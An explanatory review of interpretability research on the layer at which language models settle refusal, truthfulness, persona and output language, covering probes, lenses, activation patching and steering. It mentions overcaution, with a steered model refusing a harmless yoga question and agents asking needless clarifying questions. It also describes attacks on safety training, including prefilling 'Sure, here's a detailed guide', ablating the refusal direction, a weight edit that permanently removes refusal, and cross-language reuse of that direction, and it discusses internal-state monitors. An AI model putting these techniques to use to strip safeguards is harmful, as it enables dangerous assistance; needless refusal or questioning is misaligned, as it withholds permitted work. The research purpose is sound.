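# The depth at which language models settle refusal, truthfulness, persona and output language

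## How a language model's answer forms from layer to layer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece in a fixed sequence of steps called layers. Researchers can look inside the network partway through this sequence, so they can study how many layers it takes to settle a property of the answer, such as whether the model will refuse or which language it will write in.

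A single request can involve refusal, truthfulness, persona and output language at once. Suppose a company uses an English system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's messages, to make a chat model talk like a pirate. A user then asks in French for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house. The model can refuse or comply. Either answer can be truthful or not: a refusal may give the real reason or falsely claim ignorance of locks, and a compliant answer may describe a method that works or an invented one. The model can answer as the pirate or as an ordinary assistant, and in French or English. Here, "settle" and "decide" mean that later steps in the model's calculation no longer change the outcome. They do not imply that the model deliberates.

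The first word of a reply can show the model's persona and output language. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, a model playing a pirate opens its reply to a harmless question with "Matey". That word shows both the persona and the language, but not whether the rest of the reply will be true.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes for Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has 32 layers, and each of its embeddings has 4,096 entries.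 The 13-billion version has 40 layers and the 70-billion version has 80.

From the embedding onward, the model keeps one such list, or vector, for every token position, and each layer changes it by addition. If h(l) is the vector at some position after l layers, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The two outputs come from the two blocks in each layer. The attention block runs first and adds its output to the vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network, then calculates its output from the updated vector. The model also rescales the vector before each block, but the equation leaves this out.

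Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers communicate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same idea as a proposition, writing the state after any layer as the original embedding plus every update so far. A researcher who wants to know what a model has worked out by layer 12 examines the residual stream after that layer, because the information can only be there or in the streams at other token positions.

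Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains a number of heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of one head at position i is

sum over all j ≤ i of a(i,j) · h(j) · W

where h(j) is the vector at position j, W is a matrix that training has fixed, and the weights a(i,j) add up to 1. The weights determine which positions the head draws on, and W determines what it takes from them. In the pirate example, one head at the end of the prompt might put most of its weight on the word "pirate" and another on the French verb for breaking in. The condition j ≤ i means that a position can draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes after.

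The MLP block handles each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe its first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and its second as a matching set of vectors. The more strongly a pattern is present in the residual stream, the more of the corresponding vector the block adds. A mixture-of-experts model keeps the same update equation but replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examine Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. Each of its 19 layers except the first has 128 experts and uses six per token.

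After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary, where z_t is the score of t. Software then picks a token, usually one of the most likely.

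Since the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum (if the last rescaling is treated as fixed). Every block in every layer adds something to the scores of "Désolé" ("Sorry") and "Voici" ("Here is"). If the first 20 layers add nothing to the gap between these two scores and the last 12 add a total of 3 points in favour of "Désolé", the odds of "Désolé" over "Voici" are about 20 to 1, because exp(3) is roughly 20.

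The arithmetic does not show that the last 12 layers settled the refusal, because earlier layers can store information that affects the choice of word only later. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the entries of the residual stream, and any state has a larger or smaller amount of it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* the common hypothesis that language models represent concepts such as truth or language as directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the embeddings and the unembedding matrix mostly interact with a small fraction of the available dimensions. Layers can store information in the rest, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So layer 10 could add a vector that has almost no effect on the score of any word, and layer 25 could respond to that vector by raising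 the score of "Désolé". The word would appear late even though the refusal was decided much earlier, or at least everything the decision depended on was already in place.

Layer numbers also need care when models differ in size, because the same layer number can correspond to different relative depths (the layer number divided by the model's number of layers). Layer 16 is at 50% in a model with 32 layers, 84% in one with 19, and 20% in one with 80. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) picks the layers for its experiments by relative depth, at 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75, which are layers 14, 25 and 30 in a 40-layer model. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee that two models do the same work at the same relative depth. Numbering also varies between papers: Kompella and Mahajan count from 0 to 18, and in a 19-layer model, starting from zero instead of one shifts every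 result by five percentage points.

### The last prompt token

Even in a conversation, a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence by adding markers that show who is speaking. In the format described in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, the system prompt comes first and the user's message second, each with a role label at the start and an end-of-turn marker at the end. The header for the assistant's reply follows, made up of an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a blank line, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without such a header a model may behave strangely, for example by continuing the user's message instead of replying to it.

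Researchers take most measurements of when a model settles something at the last prompt token, which is the final token of this sequence. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give the two main reasons. The scores at this position determine the first token of the reply. And since attention gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions, this is the only one with access to the whole prompt: the pirate instruction, the French and the request.

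In a model like Llama 3.1, the template also ends every prompt with the same blank line, which has no content of its own to confuse the measurement. The residual stream at that token starts from the same embedding whether the user wants a cake recipe or a way to break into a house, so any difference between the two cases there must have come through attention at some layer. Several groups study the neighbouring template tokens for similar reasons. Arditi and colleagues call them post-instruction tokens, and Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, call them dummy tokens.

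The last prompt token's position determines the probabilities for only the first token of the reply. When the model computes later tokens, attention can again draw on every part of the prompt directly, without going through that position. A state there that clearly indicates refusal is therefore good evidence of how the reply will begin, but weaker evidence of how it will end.

### Two meanings of "deep"

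The word "deep" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to layers, as it has so far, and describe how far the calculation of a single token has gone. It can also refer to how many tokens into the reply the model is. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the second meaning in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) also use it in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which defines generation depth as the number of tokens the model has produced since the end of the prompt. Safety can be "shallow" in this sense whether refusal forms in layer 5 or layer 30. From here on, "depth" by itself means layers.

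After software picks a token and appends it to the text, the model runs through all its layers again to compute the next one. Qi and colleagues print the start of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal of the same break-in request in English. The full refusal is 325 tokens long, so at 32 layers per token it took more than 10,000 layer steps.

Each of those passes can change what an earlier pass had settled. If the reply so far reads "I cannot", a refusal is the natural continuation. If an attacker has inserted "Sure, here's a detailed guide" at the start of the model's turn, the next pass takes that phrase as input, and compliance becomes much more natural. Late layers can affect early ones only through the chosen token, because attention in each layer draws on the states produced by the layer below. What layer 25 adds at one position is therefore available to layers 26 and up at that position and all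 later ones, but not to layers 1 to 25.

The choice of token matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The last prompt token may come hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer, and the first word the model writes may reveal very little about whether it will refuse. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), openers such as "Okay" and "Alright" rise toward the top of the predictions in the late layers whether or not the model goes on to give harmful instructions. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in reasoning models depends on the chain of thought as well as the residual stream. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes models whose inclination to refuse drops in the last few tokens before the answer. A claim about the layer at which a reasoning model decides is therefore incomplete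 unless it also specifies the token.

### Why the layer of a decision matters

Researchers look for the depth at which the model settles each of the four properties in the pirate example. They use classifiers that read a property from the residual stream (probes), methods that turn a middle layer's state into a next-word prediction (lenses), and activation patching, which copies states from one run into another. These methods may give different layers for the same property. A model may represent the information that a request is harmful well before it settles on a refusal, and it may settle on a refusal well before "Désolé" becomes the most likely next word.

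Settling refusal late could make it either easier or harder for an attacker to remove. An attacker who wants the break-in instructions can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and change the residual stream while the model runs. If refusal is settled only in the last few layers, interfering there may be enough, because the earlier layers would still process the French and work out the content of an answer, and few later layers could restore the refusal. But many blocks may have contributed to the refusal by then. A change large enough to work at layer 10 could be too small at layer 28, where few layers remain to amplify it. The attacker might do better to remove whatever earlier signal the late decision depends on.

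A monitor is a program that reads the model's internal states and raises an alarm or stops the reply. A late decision could help it catch harmful requests. If a model represents a request as harmful at layer 12, say, but settles on refusal only at layer 25, a monitor at layer 12 could flag the request even when an attacker has reversed the outcome at layer 25. However, the decision could still go either way at that point. A monitor at layer 25 would indicate what the model is about to do, with almost no added delay, since the pass through all the layers finishes before any word appears. But a monitor at the final layer may provide little information beyond what the first word of the reply would reveal.

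Which of these considerations matters most has to be tested, and the answer may differ for refusal, truthfulness, persona and language. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models of roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot read or alter the internal states of the closed models that most people use.

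## How researchers measure the layer at which a decision is settled

Besides probes, lenses and activation patching, researchers use steering, which pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction to see whether the outcome changes. Each of the four methods produces a layer number, but these numbers can be many layers apart for the same decision, so the number from any one method isn't necessarily the layer where the model decides.

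### Linear probes and the readable layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on the residual stream at one layer. To build one for refusal, a researcher runs several hundred prompts through the model, saves the state h at the last prompt token after layer l, and labels each prompt by whether the model went on to refuse. The probe computes

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

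Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels. The researcher repeats this at every layer and scores each probe on prompts not used to train it. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher value than a randomly chosen answered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The readable layer is the first layer at which the probe predicts the property well.

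A high probe score shows that the model's state contains something correlated with the outcome, which may be only the topic of the prompt. If a model refuses most questions about burglary, a probe that has only learned to recognise burglary will predict refusals well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checks for this. Its probes predict which of two kinds of response a 70-billion-parameter model will give. Their balanced accuracy is 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 onward. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that did not write those responses, reaches 0.72. The prompts alone could therefore account for nearly all of the score at layer 20. Layer 36 is a better candidate for the readable layer, even though the probes outperform a shuffled-label baseline from layer 4.

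Flexible probes add another problem, because they can do some of the work themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which the model's state cannot contain, and subtracting:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control task to check nonlinear probes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The control task ruled out six apparent successes at naming an object's colour, where the probes had scored above 0.82 by exploiting how common each answer was.

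### Lenses and the visible layer

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the last steps of the model directly to the state after layer l, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

q(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. Researchers can use this formula to track the probability of "Désolé" from layer to layer. The visible layer is the first layer at which the lens shows the final outcome and after which that outcome stays the same. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same quantity, called "prediction depth", which is the number of layers after which the top-ranked token stops changing.

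The logit lens works only if the middle layers store predictions in the format that the last layer uses, and often they do not. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read. The tuned lens corrects for such differences with a learned matrix A(l) and vector b(l) for each layer:

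q(l) = softmax(W · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only A(l) and b(l), so as to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction p and the prediction of the lens:

KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log(p(t) / q(l)(t))

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree exactly.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to questions about hazardous knowledge. When the questions were multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 22 and 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. When the same questions had no answer options, the probability of the first word of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11. The layer at which a decision becomes visible is fairly definite when the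 probability rises steeply, but depends on the researcher's choice of threshold when it rises gradually.

The measured layer also depends on the lens. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the tuned lens showed answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used both lenses to follow how a model with layers numbered up to 11 completes a phrase with "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant machinery only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. However, "worst" did not become the top-ranked token until layers 9 to 11, so the visible layer was still late under the strict definition.

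One objection to the tuned lens is that it learns to forecast the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the lens's learned maps may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that merely resemble the output. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They removed individual directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and compared the effects on the lens's prediction and the model's output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens uses information that affects the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model had already reached the same answer at that layer.

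A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned map with an estimate of what the later layers would do. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it, the formula is

q(l) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

where J(l) records how a small change at layer l shifts the final state, averaged over many prompts and positions. The averaging has a cost. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average of this kind need not behave like the matrix for any single prompt.

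### Activation patching and the causal onset layer

Probes and lenses leave the model's calculation alone, so they cannot show what the outcome depends on. Activation patching changes the calculation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its internal states. During a run of the second prompt, the researcher overwrites the state at one position and layer with the saved one:

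h(l) of the second run ← h(l) of the first run

The rest of the calculation then proceeds as usual. If the copied state carries the relevant information, the model's prediction moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". With D as the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris", the size of the effect is

restoration = (D patched − D second run) / (D first run − D second run)

Researchers can test where a decision is settled by copying the state of the last prompt token from one prompt to another at a given layer. For refusal, one prompt might ask how to break into a house and the other how to paint one. A value of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the prediction completely. The causal onset layer is the first layer at which the copy changes the outcome.

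Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose refusal requires two signals, one that the request is harmful and one that the user wants instructions. Restoring only one signal has no effect, while removing either one stops the refusal. If either signal were enough alone, restoring one would produce the refusal and removing one would not stop it. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer differences in scores to probabilities, because adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. A curve of probabilities can therefore make a decision look sudden when the scores changed gradually.

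### Why a rising patching curve does not show a final decision

If a researcher replaces the last prompt token's state after the final layer with the state from another run, the model must produce that run's next word, because the next-token scores depend only on that state. Before the first layer, the state at this position is the same in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. Restoration must therefore rise from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, in any model and for any property that affects the first word.

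The restoration curve shows when information arrives at the patched position. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), where the model has to match a name with a description, copying the states at a marker token restored less than 5% of the effect before layer 13 and more than half by layer 16. The paper concludes that everything the decision needs from the name has reached the marker by layer 16 in one set of tasks and by layer 19 in another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes a stronger claim. In a model with layers numbered up to 35, it calls layers 20 to 27 the "core decision window" because restoration at the last token rose from below 10% to roughly 80% across them. However, the curve would look the same if the model had settled the choice earlier at other tokens and copied the result to the last token in those layers.

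A swap that changes the outcome doesn't show whether the copied state held the decision itself or only the information needed to make it. For example, a swap at layer 18 might carry over the information that a request is harmful, and layers 19 to 24 might then turn this into a refusal.

To find the layer at which a decision becomes irreversible, a researcher has to run the opposite test, changing something upstream at later and later layers until the change no longer affects the output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) runs both tests on a Llama model that adds a number of days to a day of the week. Swapping the state at the input day's token stops having an effect after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appears at the last token at about layer 18. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model writes a sentence of a given length. The token that names the unit of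 length carries information about the target length from about layer 4. The model last reads this information from that token at layer 18, so any copy that remains there afterwards has no effect.

A test at a single token can only show that the model has finished reading from that token. The information may have moved somewhere else, where a researcher could still change it. Commitment is the point after which changing the signal that drove a decision no longer changes the decision. A claim of commitment is stronger when the researcher follows the signal itself from layer to layer.

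### Steering, ablation and the last steerable layer

Steering and ablation both start from a direction. The usual recipe takes the average state over runs that show a property, subtracts the average over runs that do not, and scales the difference to length 1. If d is the resulting direction, then

steering: h ← h + α · d

ablation: h ← h − (d · h) · d

Steering adds a push of size α to the model's state, while ablation removes the state's component along the direction d. The last steerable layer is the last one where a fixed-size push along the signal that drives the decision still changes the outcome.

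Kompella and Mahajan provide the clearest example of measuring where a decision is settled, in the 19-layer Sarvam-30B. For harmful prompts the model had complied with, they pushed its internal state at the last position towards "harmful" each time it generated a token. Counting layers from 0, this made the model refuse 87% of the prompts at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They infer that the model settles whether to refuse or comply at around layers 11 to 12.

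That inference is plausible, but the exact layer depends on the threshold. If a push has to work on at least half the prompts, the last steerable layer among those tested is layer 10. If it only has to work twice as often as a random push, which flipped about 13%, layer 14 still qualifies. A fixed push may also become too weak before the decision is final. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between the states of refusing and complying runs grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, so the same push covers a shrinking share of it. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model's output language, found that a strength of 1 was enough at early layers for one common method, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. The evidence that a decision is settled would be stronger if researchers increased the push with depth and it still failed.

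Later layers can also undo a push. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push at a single layer changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Pushing over a range of layers changed the output too. So a failed push at one layer does not by itself show that the decision was already settled.

The choice of signal also affects the measured layer, which probably explains an apparent conflict between two studies. Nadaf found that steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens showed the right answer only at layers 28 to 32. Billa found that steering worked where the logit lens already showed the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. Nadaf's direction came from comparing prompts that had worked examples of a task with prompts that had none,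 so it encoded which task to do, such as giving an antonym. Billa's came from comparing prompts that had different answers, so it encoded a particular word. Steering towards a task has to happen before the model does the task, but steering towards a word can happen later. The definition therefore specifies the signal that drives the decision, because steering directly towards a word such as "Désolé" may work right up to the final layer.

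### One invented decision with four answers

In an invented but possible example, a 32-layer model refuses a French request for break-in instructions. By layer 6, attention has carried enough of the request's wording to the last prompt token for a probe there to predict the refusal. The request's own tokens hold a signal that it is harmful. Layer 15 uses this signal to write "refuse" into the state at the end of the user's message. Layer 18 copies that result to the last prompt token, and by layer 26 the copied result has raised the score of "Désolé" above that of every other token.

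| Measure | Invented result | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Readable layer: a probe at the last prompt token predicts refusal | 6 | 19% |
| Last steerable layer: weakening the harm signal in the request still prevents refusal | 14 | 44% |
| Causal onset layer: swapping the last prompt token's state changes the outcome | 18 | 56% |
| Visible layer: a lens shows "Désolé" from here on | 26 | 81% |

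In this example, the decision is settled at layer 15, and only the steering test shows this. Relying on the probe would place the decision nine layers too early, and relying on the lens would place it eleven layers too late. The measured layers can also fall in a different order. If the harm signal reached the last prompt token first and the model computed the refusal there, the causal onset would come before the last steerable layer.

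*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model, chooses between two tasks. Steering worked on the tokens that describe the tasks, in layers 17 to 26. Swapping the states of the end-of-turn token at all layers flipped 56.9% of choices, and the single-layer swaps covered layers 25 to 39. The paper tentatively suggests that the model forms its preference at the task tokens and then stores the choice at the end of the turn.

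All four measures need a cut-off for what counts as predicting "well" or changing the outcome. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the "critical layer" at which correct and incorrect examples in a prompt begin to lead to different answers, and set their cut-off at half of the final effect. For the 28-layer GPT-J, this fell between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all their datasets. Cut-offs of 10% or 90% could have given other layers, and the difference would be largest where the effect builds up gradually.

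### Why information can be readable long before it has an effect

A probe can use any difference between states that helps it predict, but later layers respond only to the patterns that their weights pick out. The residual stream can therefore hold a good deal of information that nothing later in the model uses. Even when the model does use some information, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it.

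Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, show how large the gap can be. Their models act as agents in a small workspace with three items. A user might tell the model to ship the draft addressed to Sam when there is exactly one such draft, and the model must reply with either an action or a question. Four of the five model families asked an unnecessary question in 84% to 90% of such cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, in 36%. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict from the last prompt token whether the model would ask. They then used the probe's direction d to change the state:

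h ← h + (c − d · h) · d

This intervention sets the state's coordinate along the direction d to a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In the mild version, c was the average for cases in which the model had acted. In the strong version, c was past that average by the distance between the asking and acting averages.

| Model | Layers | Chosen layer (relative depth) | Questions turned into actions, strong change | Mild change |
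|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 28 (78%) | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 21 (81%) | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 21 (66%) | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 22 (55%) | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 22 (55%) | 100% | 75% |

The probes did better than chance from layer 0 in all five families and were almost perfect by the middle to late layers. Layer 0 must mean the state after the first layer has run, because before that the state at this token contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Probes this early detect the content of the prompt. On Qwen, a classifier that used only the prompt's text and a few facts about the items reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99.

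Of the layers tested, the change worked best in training at depths of 55% to 81%, but the effect sometimes began earlier. In OLMo-3 it was already strong at layer 17 (53% depth), while in Qwen it was absent at layer 20 and reached 23% at layer 24 (67% depth). The causal effect therefore began somewhat past half depth in some families and later in others, long after the probes had become informative. The direction clearly affects the decision, but the mild change, which moved it to a typical value, usually did not reverse the decision. In four families it worked on only 12% to 20% of cases.

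Zavattari and colleagues also trained a probe for whether the request was ambiguous. In four model families, the probe read "unambiguous" even when the model went on to ask a clarifying question. Pushing the state further towards "unambiguous" prevented at most 1 of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. The models represented that the request was unambiguous, which should have stopped them from asking, but at that position the representation had almost no effect on whether they asked.

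Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found an even wider gap between probing and steering in six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 to 36 layers. Each size was tested at eight stages of training. Probes scored at least 0.99 in all 48 combinations, but in 43 of them, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in random directions. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse. The results show that a nearly perfect probe can supply a direction that is useless for steering. However, the tasks were small and each test used a single push at one layer, so Pythia may still use the information that the probes detected.

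A probe that works at a late layer may be reading information the model no longer uses. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), changing how early layers represented the size of numbers had a modest effect on a model's comparisons. Late layers also represented size in an orderly way, but interventions there did not affect the comparisons.

### Controls

A large enough push in any direction can change what a model writes, so a steering result means little without random directions of the same size for comparison. Kompella and Mahajan's push towards "harmful" at layer 10 produced refusals in 65% of cases in their main test, about five times as many as a random push. Xun turns this comparison into a score:

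z = (e − μ) / s

where e is the average effect of the push, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random pushes of equal size at the same layer. The random control in the agent study was weaker. None of its random directions had an effect at the chosen layers, but along a random direction the average states for asking and acting almost coincide, so the procedure barely moved the state. The control rules out errors in the machinery, but it leaves open whether a random push as large as the strong change would have worked. A second control in that study was more revealing. On Gemma, a direction for the general style of asking questions turned all 76 questions into actions at the mild setting, compared with 9 for the probe's own direction.

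Patching has an equivalent problem, because it copies everything in a state. If a state from a refused prompt makes another run refuse, it may have carried a judgement about that request or just a general tendency to refuse. Researchers can distinguish these by copying states from unrelated prompts (shuffled donors) or an average over many prompts, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) does for translation.

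Searching over many layers and push sizes will also turn up some good results by luck. Zavattari and colleagues chose the layer and push size on training cases, then tested that choice once on new test cases. For OLMo-3, the success rate was 72%. It would have been 80% if they had picked the best layer using the test cases.

The intervention also has to leave the output usable. CLaS-Bench reports that strong pushes at early layers severely damaged the coherence of the text. A measure based on two competing words can miss this damage, because a patch that simply disrupts the model also lowers the probability of the favoured answer, and its rival appears to gain. In the agent study, Qwen wrote full replies after the change, of which 99% were well-formed actions and 95% picked the right item. Kompella and Mahajan found that their push led the model to refuse only 4% of harmless prompts, but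 they did not measure its effect on fluency. Billa measures side effects on 50 unrelated prompts, using the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push.

Finally, an intervention at one layer or token can miss information that the model spreads across several. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers over blocks of five layers because the effect is not concentrated in any single layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between the base version of OLMo 2 and a version with further training. Below layer 12, swapping the states at all positions had the clearest effect, and the instruction at the start of the prompt accounted for a third to a half of the difference by itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images made up of several panels. In four of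 them, copying the state of a single token moved the model's answer to a different panel in 65.5% to 84% of cases. In Gemma 3 and Idefics3, it did so in only 30.5% to 38.5%. Yet all six models lost most of their correct answers when later tokens could not draw on the token where the model determines which panel to use. Patching only the last prompt token would make a decision spread out like this look later or weaker than it is.

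## Refusal: recognising harm and deciding in the middle layers

Most research on the depth of refusal builds on Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Those models are now old and later studies have complicated the result, but most of these studies still find their directions in the same way.

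### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer, and at every template token after the instruction, they took the difference between the two groups' average states (difference-in-means). Each difference was a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160. They tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and, for each model, kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

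They added the direction only at the layer it came from but removed it at every layer, in both cases at all token positions. On 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused, removing the direction led the models to give unsafe answers. On 100 harmless requests, adding it led the models to refuse. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

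An attacker can also make the removal permanent by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

W ← W − r · rᵀ · W

After this edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79% of 159 harmful requests from a standard test set. Llama-2 7B complied with 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it.

Removing a direction at every layer does not show where the model uses it, but the depth that yields the best direction is slightly more informative. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the weight edit on three newer models and chose the layer for each by testing several depths. The best layer was 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (41% depth), 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (50%) and 19 of 32 in OLMo-3-7B (59%).

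The layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most is usually not the best one for controlling refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the difference in a 28-layer model with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within each group. It peaked at layers 6 to 10, with values of 2.39 to 2.49. Layer 7 had the highest value, but its direction did not both stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, at any strength. When the study used the direction from its selected layer, removing it eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of harmless ones. The states at layer 7 clearly contain information about harm, but the model's refusals do not seem to depend on it in that form.

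Later work has mostly kept the method but dropped the idea that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), found a cone of directions that each control refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer model, into one part that produces talk about safety and another that produces more general deflection. The deflecting part has an effect from layer 9 (21% depth) and the safety part only from layer 20 (48%), so a single layer number for refusal in this model would hide the difference.

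*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from prompts in one language also works in others, if safety training covered the first language. An attacker could therefore find the direction with English prompts and use it on the French request for break-in instructions.

The effect of removing the refusal direction depends on the model and the method. Reblitz-Richardson removed it by editing the weights, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. In another test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights unchanged and removed the direction from the residual stream at layer 16 only, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously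 refused.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered, so a direction from this comparison could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

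Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the prompt. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, and only the template's closing tokens lie between them. Deleting those closing tokens may make a model stop refusing a harmful request. They found that at the end of the instruction, the states group by whether the request is harmful, so a harmful request that the model goes on to accept looks like the harmful requests it refuses. At the last prompt token, the states group by whether the model refuses, so the same request now looks like the harmless requests it accepts.

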